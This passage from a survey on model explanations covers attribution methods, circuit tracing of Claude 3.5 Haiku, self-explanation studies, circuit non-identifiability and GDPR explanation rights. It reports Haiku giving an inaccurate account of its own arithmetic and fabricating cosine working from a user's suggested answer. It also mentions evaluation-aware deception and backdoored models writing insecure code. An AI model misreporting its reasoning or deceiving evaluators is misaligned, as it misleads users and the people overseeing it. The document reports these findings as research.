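These results undermine a common kind of behavioural explanation, but they don't show that explaining a decision requires examining the model's internals. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the exact question and then running the model on many altered inputs. Suppose the question is whether an X-ray classifier relies on a ten-pixel watermark. If the output can't change by more than the input does, testing about 20,000 inputs would detect a real dependence more than 90% of the time and never produce a false alarm. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, so the method soon becomes impractical for larger groups.

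*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a more negative result, that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions if one group of features is correlated. It also proves a positive result for attributions that score groups of features. In the loan model, such an attribution could give debt and history one combined score.

### When methods disagree

Someone who doesn't trust one attribution method may try several, but the results often conflict. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan denial where a past bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

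The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. They trained a neural network on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants and used each method to rank the seven features by importance. For 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods, the two rankings were negatively correlated for multiple defendants. On a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, the rankings of image patches by LIME and a version of SHAP had a correlation of 0.90, but the rankings of single pixels by two gradient-based methods had a correlation of 0.001.

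In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists and researchers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. For the rejected loan applicant, LIME with a very narrow neighbourhood gives low debt a weight of 0, while the Shapley value is +1/12. Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. Knowing the mechanism wouldn't settle which to use, because all six methods depend only on how the output varies with the input. The data scientists needed to decide what they wanted to know before choosing a method.

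*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) tries to solve the problem during training by letting engineers adjust how much explanation methods disagree. This may spare users some confusion, but agreement between methods is weak evidence that their explanations are correct. For their proof, Bilodeau and colleagues construct models for which every complete and linear method gives the same misleading value.

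### Tracing the steps behind one output

A claim about the steps a model took needs evidence from inside the model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to collect this evidence for a single output of a language model. The method produces an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the internal steps that led from one prompt to one token. The researchers work at Anthropic, and the models they studied include Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in October 2024.

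A language model of this kind has two main components. Attention moves information from one word's position to another, and blocks of neurons process the information at each position. Since single neurons are hard to interpret, the researchers train a substitute for the neuron blocks, called a cross-layer transcoder. It learns to reproduce the blocks' outputs using many features (here, patterns of activation rather than inputs), of which only a few hundred are active at any position. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features.

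In a smaller test model, the version with the substitute picked the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add correction terms, called error nodes, that make up the difference between the substitute and the original. They also hold fixed the attention pattern, the record of which positions the model drew information from. The corrected version then reproduces the original's output on that prompt exactly.

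With attention fixed, the direct influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

strength of link = activation of the first feature × weight between the two.

The links into a feature add up to the input it receives. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so software removes the least influential parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, which explain 20% less of the behaviour. Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

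The graph describes the corrected substitute, which could reach the same output differently from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it with a form of patching. They suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

### Adding 36 and 59

When Haiku completes "36+59=" with 95, the graph shows two main parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path computes the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature that acts like an entry in a memorised addition table, which leads to features for a sum ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95, a number near 92 that ends in 5.

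The researchers tested this by setting groups of features to the negative of their normal values.

| Features suppressed | Effect |
|---|---|
| First number ends in 6 | The last-digit path collapses, the estimate mostly survives, and Haiku answers 98 |
| Second number ends in 9 | Haiku answers 91 |
| Rough size of either number | The estimate collapses and the last-digit path survives |

The answer 98 looks as if Haiku added 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same logic, Haiku should have answered 92 in the second test, because 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but it answered 91. So Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

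*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found the same table entry active in text that contains no sums. In a list of academic citations, Haiku had to predict the year volume 36 of a journal appeared. The volume number ends in 6, the year before the journal's first volume ended in 9, and the correct year was 1995. When the researchers replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

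They also asked Haiku how it got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the method schools teach, but the graph for that conversation contained the same parallel paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process.

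The features for a sum near 92 stayed active when the researchers suppressed the last-digit path. This is better evidence against Haiku's account than the output of 98, because someone using the school method can't settle the tens digit before knowing whether to carry. Someone who used that method but misread 36 as 39 would also get 98.

Haiku's explanation is therefore faithful to its behaviour but not to its mechanism. The school method gives the right answer to every sum, so it predicts Haiku's output whenever Haiku is right. Someone who only wanted to predict Haiku's next answer could use the explanation safely, but anyone trying to repair a mistake in its arithmetic would look for a carrying step that the researchers never found.

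### What the graph leaves out

The graph for addition is one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs covered only a small fraction of the mechanism.

One major gap is attention, because the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. For example, Haiku chose option B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced this choice to features for the correct option and the letter B, but did not show how Haiku identified 1945 as the correct answer.

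Error nodes leave another gap because nobody can interpret them. Haiku refused when a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling. Nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

The graph also normally contains only active features, but a model's answer can depend on a feature staying inactive. Haiku has features that lead it to decline questions it can't answer, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why Haiku confidently invents a fact, researchers need to know why those features were inactive. They found this circuit by comparing prompts about the basketball player Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

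Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and in the corrected substitute. The effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match), but the differences grew over later layers. They conclude that their descriptions may be accurate only at a very coarse level.

Even a perfect graph would explain only one output. The researchers recompute the attention pattern and the error nodes for every prompt, and different prompts activate different features. They wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them. A graph is therefore like the record of Program B's steps for the rejected applicant, which leaves out the line that handles people with sufficient income.

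Some of the substitute's weights between features are the same for every prompt, so they could in principle provide a general account. But many large weights have no effect because they connect features that are never active together. The researchers got a clearer picture by studying all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and keeping only the features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections made sense, and they formed a more general version of the graph for 36 + 59. This is a global account of one narrow skill in the substitute, not of the whole model. It may not be the only correct account, since different circuits can sometimes reproduce the same behaviour.

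### Can a model explain its own decisions?

Haiku's account of its addition was harmless, but a false account can hide a fault. In another experiment, Haiku had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, which it can't do without a calculator. The user said they had got 4. Haiku's written working gave the cosine as 0.8, but the graph showed that it had got this number by dividing the user's answer by 5.

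When Lindsey and colleagues changed the user's suggestion on the cosine problem, Haiku's working changed to match. When they did the same with a problem that required the square root of 0.64, Haiku kept the correct answer whatever the user suggested. Anyone could have learned from this test, without looking inside the model, that Haiku's working on the cosine problem depended on the suggestion. The graph also showed how Haiku used it.

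Single cases can't show how often self-explanations are misleading. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured whether such explanations help people or programs predict what a model will do. They asked 18 language models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, to make yes/no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain each one. A second model, the predictor, then guessed, once without the explanation and once with it, how the first would judge a similar case that differed in at most two features. The study used 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven real datasets.

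The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 30%, because accuracy rose by 9 of a possible 30 percentage points. Every model's explanations helped on average, with gains between 11% and 37%. None came close to 100%, partly because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, this inconsistency limited the possible gain to about 78%, but the actual gain was 36%.

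The average gain ranged from 6% on moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare to 43% on diabetes. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car go straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. For the models with reported figures, all five predictors guessed wrong after seeing about 6% to 15% of the explanations.

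Mayne and colleagues also tested whether a model has special knowledge of itself. They replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations produced larger gains in all five model families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. In the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with another model's.

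The researchers see this as evidence that self-explanations contain information an outsider can't get. The difference is consistent, but about nine-tenths of the benefit came from explanations written without access to the model's internals. Most of what the predictors learned was therefore a sensible reason for the answer, which any capable model could supply.

The experiment measures faithfulness to behaviour, though Mayne and colleagues present it partly as a test of a model's true reasoning. Haiku's account of carrying the 1 could score very well on it. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that an average is not enough for anyone who needs protection from the worst case, and that the models had no clear incentive to hide their reasons. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), both human users and language models made predictions with and without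 explanations. Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too.

### Training models to give better accounts

Models may learn to explain themselves by imitating human explanations, but researchers could instead train them on facts about the models' own workings. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, using results from existing interpretability methods as training data.

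In one task, the researchers ran the model Qwen3-8B on a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of", replaced an internal value with one from a run on "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the answer changed and to what. In another, they added a hint such as "Hint: B" to a multiple-choice question and recorded whether removing it changed the answer. They then trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to predict these outcomes in words. For comparison, they trained a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the same material about Qwen.

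| Model that predicts what Qwen3-8B will do | Patching outcomes exactly right | Hint outcomes exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without training | 5% | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54% | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64% | 83% |

Without training, Qwen almost never predicted that removing a hint would change its answer, although it did in about half of the cases. The trained copy did far better than both the untrained model and the trained outsider.

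Li and colleagues conclude that models have *privileged access* to their own workings, meaning that a model can learn to explain itself more accurately than other models can learn to explain it. A third task suggests that being similar to the explained model matters more than being the same model. The explainers had to describe which inputs activate a given feature of Llama-3.1-8B, and a language model graded the descriptions from 0 to 100. Llama-3.1-8B's own descriptions averaged 76. Its close relatives Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 77, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored between 64 and 74. Explainers did best when their internal activations resembled those of the model they described.

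The patching task shows that a model can learn to make true statements about its mechanism as well as its behaviour. But the statements cover narrow matters that the researchers had already measured by other means. Strictly speaking, the trained copy also describes the original model rather than itself, because training changes the copy. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) studied this kind of change by training models on fixed explanations of behaviour. It found that the models' explanations described their new behaviour better than the old behaviour in the training material.

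Li and colleagues warn that a better understanding of itself could also help a model deceive people, for example by recognising when it is being evaluated. They recommend checking self-explanations against other methods when the stakes are high.

### A test that could settle the dispute

The dispute is largely about whether knowing the mechanism improves predictions about untried inputs. Researchers could test this by giving groups of predictors different explanations of the same decision, then asking every group what the model will do next. To illustrate the possible results with the loan model, suppose the bank runs Program B and the predictors have to work out verdicts from an explanation of the original rejection. The last column covers the earlier faulty entry, where someone types a 2 instead of a 1 for low debt.

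| What the predictor knows | Valid applications it settles, out of 16 | Does it settle the faulty entry? |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient income and no guarantor guarantee a rejection | 4 | No |
| The same, and adding either one to this application would bring approval | 6 | No |
| The line of Program B that handled this applicant | 8 | Yes |
| All of Program B | 16 | Yes |

The short explanations are enough for the applicant, who wants to know about small changes to one application. They don't cover an unexpected input, for which Program A and Program B give different verdicts.

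With a language model, the groups could receive a tested counterfactual, a set of Shapley values, an attribution graph, the model's own explanation, or another model's explanation of the same answer. A control group would receive no explanation. The new inputs should include some close to the original and some very different from it, such as prompts that trigger a hidden behaviour like the insecure code that Hubinger and colleagues trained their models to write. The predictors should also forecast what happens when researchers patch internal components, since an explanation could pass the rest of the test and still be wrong about the mechanism.

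Experiments so far cover parts of this design. Mayne and colleagues tested self-explanations on similar inputs, and Li and colleagues tested forecasts of patching results, but neither compared these explanations with attribution graphs. Such a comparison would have to give every group the same amount of time, because a graph with hundreds of nodes may contain the answer but not help anyone find it.

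If the graphs improved only predictions about patching, engineers would still need them, but people asking about a decision would not. If they also improved predictions about very different inputs, explanations of behaviour would omit something that matters to anyone who relies on the model in new situations. If they improved neither, supporters of mechanisms would have to show that the graphs are still too incomplete for a fair test.

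## Does a network have a single mechanism to be found?

At the level of arithmetic, a network has exactly one mechanism. Nobody can follow that arithmetic in a large network, so researchers look for a shorter account, such as a circuit or a simple program. The question of how a network works has a single answer at this level only if exactly one such account meets the standards researchers set. In practice, a great many accounts can meet the usual standards, even in a network of seven neurons.

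### Every explanation of a tiny network

Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if enough data would determine its value. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable in a similar sense. They used networks so small that a computer could check every candidate explanation. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output neuron. It computes exclusive or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

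One way to study such a network is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and kept those that made no errors. They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, with a cut-off above which its activation counts as 1. They accepted an interpretation if the gates agreed with the activations throughout.

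The other way is to write a program first and then look for neurons that act as its variables. Méloux and colleagues tested each proposed match between neurons and variables with interchange interventions, the swaps between two runs described earlier. They accepted a match only if the network and the program gave the same output after every swap.

The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 explanations in total. The program-first search covered only two programs. Both matched perfectly, and the search found 159 ways to place them in the network.

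These totals exaggerate the disagreement. For a second network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues tried 56 formulas and list the four that match. Two of them amount to "at least one input is 1, and not both" and "it is false that both are 1 or neither is", which are the same calculation with the labels 0 and 1 swapped on the intermediate values. The other two also differ only in their labels, and both add a redundant second check that at least one input is 1. Similarly, the 24 interpretations of one circuit include two that differ only in what a neuron would do if both inputs were 1 and both were 0 at the same time, which can't happen in an ordinary run.

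Some of the disagreement is real, though. In the same network, either of two neurons could represent "at least one input is 1". An engineer looking for where the network represents this gets two answers, and might repair one neuron without realising that the other matters too.

Méloux and colleagues then varied the networks and their training.

| Change | Circuit-first search | Program-first search |
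|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers widened from two neurons to five | Median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 | Median rose from 8 to 3,700 |
| One network trained on several logic gates at once | Fewer explanations per gate, up to four gates | Fewer explanations per gate, up to four gates |
| Noise added to the training inputs | Average number of circuits fell from 52 to 29, but interpretations rose from 107,000 to 285,000 | No clear change |
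| Some inputs much more common than others in training | More circuits | No clear change |
| Training continued to a much lower error | Little change | Slightly fewer matching programs |

Fewer than 2% of the networks of different widths had exactly one program-first match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. To stay manageable, the search excluded circuits that contained most of the network, so the true circuit-first counts are higher.

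The decline in the second row of the table offers some hope for larger models, since a language model performs a huge number of tasks with the same neurons, but it levelled off after four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers, which were only three neurons wide, contained 3,209 valid circuits. Joining the rest of the network to any one of them gives a working circuit for the whole. The researchers had made those layers narrow enough to search, so this result can't show how many circuits an ordinary image classifier has. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should explain why it would.

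### How a flexible mapping can match the wrong program

A deeper problem with the program-first approach is that many different programs may match the same network. A network may spread one variable over many neurons, so before making a swap, researchers usually pass the activations through an *alignment map*, a reversible function that re-expresses them so that each variable has its own place. Most researchers allow only linear maps, which can rotate the activations but not bend them. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this restriction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without it, under certain conditions, any program matches any network that gives the same outputs.

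For example, suppose the bank's loan model is a neural network that works like Program B, and an engineer wants to "prove" that it runs Program A, which counts favourable features.

1. The engineer numbers the 16 possible applicants. The alignment map translates each applicant's activations into two slots and writes the applicant's number in both.
2. The engineer declares that the first slot holds Program A's count. This works for every ordinary run, because anyone who knows the applicant's number can look up the count.
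3. The engineer swaps the first slot of the rejected applicant with that of someone who has low debt, a clean history and a guarantor. The two slots now hold different numbers, which never happens in an ordinary run, so the engineer is free to choose which activations this mixture translates back into.
4. Program A predicts approval, because the count is now 3. The engineer therefore chooses activations that lead the network to approve.

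There are 16 × 16 = 256 ways to fill the two slots, and 240 of them are mixtures. If the engineer treats each mixture this way, the network will agree with Program A after every swap because the answers come from the map, even though the network never counts anything.

Sutter and colleagues' proof generalises this trick, given five conditions. It must be possible to number the inputs, as with text and digital images. No layer may lose information about the input, or two applicants would have to share a number. For each possible output, every layer must have some activations that lead to it, so that the map always has a suitable place to send a mixture. The network must have enough neurons and layers for the program's variables, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer. Finally, the network and the program must agree on ordinary inputs, so a program that approved everyone could not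 match the bank's network.

Sutter and colleagues consider these conditions reasonable. They prove that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, almost surely preserve all information about the input before training, when their weights are random. The proof treats activations as exact real numbers, but computers round them.

### Untrained models that pass the test

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps on real networks, including Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. The models' task was to complete sentences that mention two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and end with "Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The candidate program has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named.

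With a flexible map, the program matched untrained models of every size after essentially 100% of swaps, even though these models had random parameters and couldn't do the task. The theorem doesn't predict this result, because it assumes that the network solves the task. With a linear map, the largest model's score rose roughly in step with its ability to do the task and came close to perfect only after full training.

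The researchers tested the maps on new sentences that reused names from the maps' training data. When they tested the largest model with new names, the flexible map failed on the untrained version of the model but still scored perfectly on the trained one. The map for the untrained model had apparently learned particular names rather than the variable.

In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues used a task that two different programs can solve. The input was three pairs of items, and the output was "true" if the second pair matched and at least one other pair did too. The first program checks whether the first two pairs both match, then whether the last two both match, and returns "true" if either check succeeds. The second program checks the second pair once, separately checks whether the first or third pair matches, and returns "true" if both checks succeed. The researchers trained some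 networks to use the first program and others to use the second, so they knew in advance which program each network should match. They then tried to match both programs to each network. The table gives the share of swaps that matched from the second layer on.

| Program the network learned to use | That program, linear map | The rival program, linear map | Either program, flexible map |
|---|---|---|---|
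| Tests the second pair twice | About 100% | About 75% | Almost no difference |
| Tests the second pair once | About 100% | About 65% | About 100% |

Linear maps distinguished the program that the researchers had trained into the network from the rival program, but flexible maps did not. This is good evidence for restricting the maps, though the networks were small and had been trained to store the program's variables in separate neurons, which ordinary networks may not do.

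The experiment also shows that testing on new inputs is not always enough. The flexible maps did well on swaps that were not in their training data, but they still matched the wrong program. In the experiment with names, by contrast, the test inputs differed from the training inputs in a way that mattered to the hypothesis, because a program that tracks which person gives something should work for any two people.

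### Features that differ from one run to the next

Some methods, such as the sparse autoencoder, don't start from a proposed program. A sparse autoencoder learns its features from random starting values. Barez and colleagues report Paulo and Belrose's finding that different random starts can produce substantially different features, even with the same model and data. Often fewer than half of the features recur. Common features with a clear meaning tend to recur, while rare ones vary a lot, and broad groups of related features may be more consistent than the individual features in them.

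The model is identical in all these runs, so the variation comes from the method. A feature that appears in only one run could be an artefact, or one of more real patterns than a limited set of features can hold. Researchers can't tell which from recurrence alone, but recurrence still affects what they can claim. Barez and colleagues point out that if two autoencoder designs differ by less than two runs of the same design do, researchers can't attribute the difference to the design.

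A small example shows why there may be no unique answer to recover. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and an autoencoder describes their activations with three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The activations (2, 1) then have two descriptions:

(2, 1) = (1, 0) + (1, 1)

(2, 1) = 2 × (1, 0) + (0, 1).

Each description uses two directions, so preferring fewer features doesn't decide between them. A unique description is guaranteed if the directions are close enough to perpendicular. Barez and colleagues think large language models are unlikely to meet this condition because they have many related features. Some researchers have responded by fine-tuning a language model together with its autoencoder to push the directions towards right angles. This makes the features easier to recover, but they are features of the altered model rather than the original.

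Which features an autoencoder learns also depends on how many it has. A small autoencoder may have one feature for the word "bank", while a larger one has separate features for investment banks and river banks. Researchers call this *feature splitting*.

### Comparing a finding with chance

The untrained Pythia models serve as a control. If a method succeeds equally well on random parameters, its success on a trained model is no evidence about what training produced. Méloux and colleagues similarly found that untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate also had several valid explanations.

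Barez and colleagues recommend another control for circuits. Let M be a measure of performance on the behaviour in question. For a set of components S, they define

necessity = 1 − (M with S disabled) / (M normally)

sufficiency = (M with everything except S disabled) / (M normally).

Researchers should compare both scores with those of randomly chosen sets of the same size. Suppose that disabling a circuit of ten neurons lowers a model's performance by 30%. The circuit stands out if only two of 1,000 random sets of ten neurons lower performance at least as much, but not if 200 do. Barez and colleagues complain that many papers leave out such baselines, and that some report only hand-picked examples.

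This comparison is one part of a set of five criteria that they propose for any mechanistic claim.

| Criterion | What researchers check |
|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether the importance a method assigns to a component matches the measured effect of intervening on it |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the account covers |
| Stability | Whether the result survives new random starts, different settings and rephrased inputs |
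| Causal validity | Whether the components are necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, and affect little else |
| Human interpretability | Whether people who see the explanation predict the model better or fix more of its errors |

These criteria would eliminate many bad explanations, including those that fit by luck. They don't guarantee that only one will remain, because several can do much better than chance. Each of the 85 XOR circuits reproduces the network's output perfectly, so sufficiency can't rank them. Requiring necessity can even rule out every candidate. If a network consists of two circuits that share no neurons and each works alone, disabling one leaves the other working, so neither is necessary. Barez and colleagues accept that other measures might be as good as theirs, and that the passing thresholds may lack a theoretical basis.

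### Preferring the simpler account

Méloux and colleagues doubt that another natural response, choosing the simplest explanation, will be enough. They report that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they ask whether researchers should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it has one more component.

Judging explanations by their simplicity works better against the engineer's trick with the loan model if the alignment map counts as part of the explanation. Program A is short, but the map that matches it to the bank's network needs 240 specially chosen entries, while Program B needs no such list. Researchers faced the same issue a few years ago with probes, the small classifiers that read information from a network's activations, because a powerful enough probe can learn a task by itself. Some proposed measuring how much information the probe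 needs, and others proposed checking how well it can memorise random labels. Sutter and colleagues note that this debate never produced an agreed way to trade accuracy against complexity. Almost any reasonable trade-off gives the right answer in cases as extreme as the engineer's map, but closer cases will remain disputed.

Allowing only linear maps is a crude way to enforce simplicity, and it could hide real mechanisms. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix, and that some networks store information in ways that linear methods miss. They advise researchers to use linear maps when they have reason to think the variable has a linear form, and otherwise to report how the score changes as the map becomes more complex.

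### Several correct descriptions

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) object to the idea of a "One True Decomposition", a single correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules without arguing about which level is the real one. A neuron's firing is a single step in one mechanism, but it also has its own mechanism, which involves ion channels opening and closing. On this view, feature splitting is a problem only if one assumes that a network has one correct set of features. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it helps people understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene.

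This is convincing for descriptions at different levels. A feature for "bank" and two features for kinds of bank can both be accurate, just as a map of a country and a map of one of its cities can be. Likewise, the coarse program from the earlier patching test (none, some or all of the three lesser features) correctly describes both Program A and Program B.

But Méloux and colleagues anticipated this point by keeping the purpose of the explanation and the type of simplification fixed, so that rival accounts would answer the same question. In Sutter and colleagues' experiment, the program that tests the second pair once and the program that tests it twice are also equally detailed. Appealing to levels doesn't make both accounts true, because a network that tests the pair once differs from one that tests it twice.

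Different explanations of the same decision don't always compete. A loan applicant with all four features, for example, has four minimal sufficient reasons for approval. Nobody needs to choose among them, because each is only a set of facts that guarantees approval. The claim that a circuit can reproduce the network's output by itself is similarly limited, so it can be true of 85 circuits at once.

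The conflict begins when someone makes the stronger claim that the network normally reaches its output through a particular circuit and sequence of steps. The uniqueness theorem for global sufficient reasons can't resolve this conflict because it has no counterpart for circuits. Sometimes a network uses two routes together, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it added 36 and 59.

### What would settle the matter

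Two accounts of a mechanism compete only if they predict different results for some input or intervention. Program A and Program B compete because they give different verdicts on the faulty entry. Williams and colleagues recommend looking for such differences in behaviour, including odd cases and patterns of breakdown typical of one algorithm but not another. Researchers with two candidate circuits could do the same, and could also look for a patch that should have different effects under the two circuits. Two accounts that no possible test can separate, such as the formulas that only swap 0 and 1, differ only in notation.

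Such tests can reject particular rival explanations, but researchers also need to know which general standards to trust. The best way to find out is to build networks with a known mechanism, as Sutter and colleagues did, and check which standards identify that mechanism and reject the alternatives. Barez and colleagues likewise suggest building benchmarks from models with known mechanisms. The networks would need to be larger than those used so far and perform many tasks at once, because the number of rival explanations depends on both network size and the number of tasks. Researchers could then apply the standards that succeed to ordinary networks. If many conflicting accounts still passed, and further tests kept finding each one right in some cases and wrong in others, those networks would probably have no single mechanism at that level of description.

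## Which explanation helps people, and which does the law require?

An accurate explanation of a model can still fail to help its reader use the model, correct it or get a different result. To find out whether explanations help, researchers have to give them to people and measure what those people do. This evidence is still limited, but courts and legislators have already had to decide what explanations companies must provide.

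### Experiments with users

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Their first experiment had 1,250 participants. About a fifth worked without a model, and the researchers randomly assigned the rest to one of four versions of it. The model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw its formula or did not. All four versions made the same predictions, so any difference in people's behaviour came from the presentation. For each test apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

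People who saw the formula with two features were the best at guessing the model's predictions. This is simulatability, the first of Lipton's levels of transparency. But they didn't follow the predictions more closely than the others did. The model made large mistakes on some unusual apartments, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and people who could see the formula were worse at noticing and correcting them. The researchers, who ran four experiments with 3,800 participants in total, suspected that the visible formula gave people too much to attend to.

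The result is not very surprising, because these mistakes were not in the arithmetic. A loan officer who knows the bank's formula can check every sum and still not notice that a guarantor has just gone bankrupt. But the experiment doesn't show that an explanation of a single decision would have worked better, since no group received one.

Two smaller studies did compare the two kinds of explanation. In *Explaining Models* (2019), Dodge, Liao and colleagues asked about 160 online workers to judge the fairness of a model that predicted reoffending. Some explanations described the whole model, while others concerned one defendant, for example by stating that the prediction would have been different for someone of another race. Different types of explanation helped people notice faults that ran through the whole model and unfair differences between two particular cases.

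Radensky, Downey and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems*, tested a program that recommends research papers. In a controlled study with 30 people, explaining both single recommendations and the whole model seemed to help people work out how to get better recommendations more than either explanation did alone. For quickly spotting bad recommendations, explaining only the whole model seemed better than explaining both. The apparent conflict with the apartment study may arise because people know which papers interest them, whereas few participants would have known what an unusual New York apartment is worth. The study is also weak evidence about explaining loan decisions, because it was small and involved choosing papers.

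Explanations may not improve decisions at all. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two alone, and providing explanations made no significant difference. Rogha calls the hoped-for result, in which the team beats both the person and the machine, "complementary team performance". The pooled figure can't be used to rank kinds of explanation because it combines many of them. In 2026 experiments by Mayne and colleagues, models' explanations of single answers improved predictions of the models' behaviour, but no group received a description of the whole model.

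### A legal distinction from 2017

European lawyers argued over a similar pair of explanations when the EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Many people believed that the regulation gave individuals a right to have automated decisions explained. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) denied this in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They distinguished two things that a company might explain:

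- *system functionality*, meaning the general logic of the system and its intended consequences, such as its criteria or its decision tree
- a *specific decision*, meaning the reasons and individual circumstances behind one result, such as how the system weighted this person's features.

They also distinguished explanations by when they are given. Before a decision, a company can explain only how the system works in general. Afterwards, it can also explain the reasons for that particular decision. For example, a bank could tell all applicants before they apply that it considers income, debt, credit history and guarantors. It would have to process an application before it could tell a rejected applicant that their income was too low and that they lacked a guarantor.

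Their legal argument was that the GDPR's binding text covers only functionality. Companies must give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" when collecting their data, before making any decision. People can also ask for this information later under Article 15's right of access, but that article repeats the same words and refers to "envisaged" consequences, which suggests a forecast rather than an account of a decision already made. The regulation mentions an explanation of the decision reached only in a recital, part of the preamble that helps judges interpret the law but isn't binding.

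The distinction is mainly between global and local explanations. It doesn't separate behaviour from mechanism, since a list of criteria and a decision tree both count as functionality. Global and local explanations can also overlap. Selbst and Powles argued in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that if a system always treats the same data in the same way, a full enough account of its logic also explains each decision. This is true of the short loan formula, but not of a vague notice that lists the criteria, or of a neural network whose weights nobody can follow. So how much an applicant learns from "the logic involved" depends on how much detail the law requires. *The Right to Explanation* (2025) still described the existence of a true right to explanation in the GDPR as contested.

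### The refused phone contract

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, took up the question in Case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer's credit standing insufficient. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), the customer actually had a good credit score. An Austrian court ruled in a final decision that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to provide meaningful information about the logic involved. The court that had to enforce this ruling didn't know what it required the company to do, so it asked the Court of Justice.

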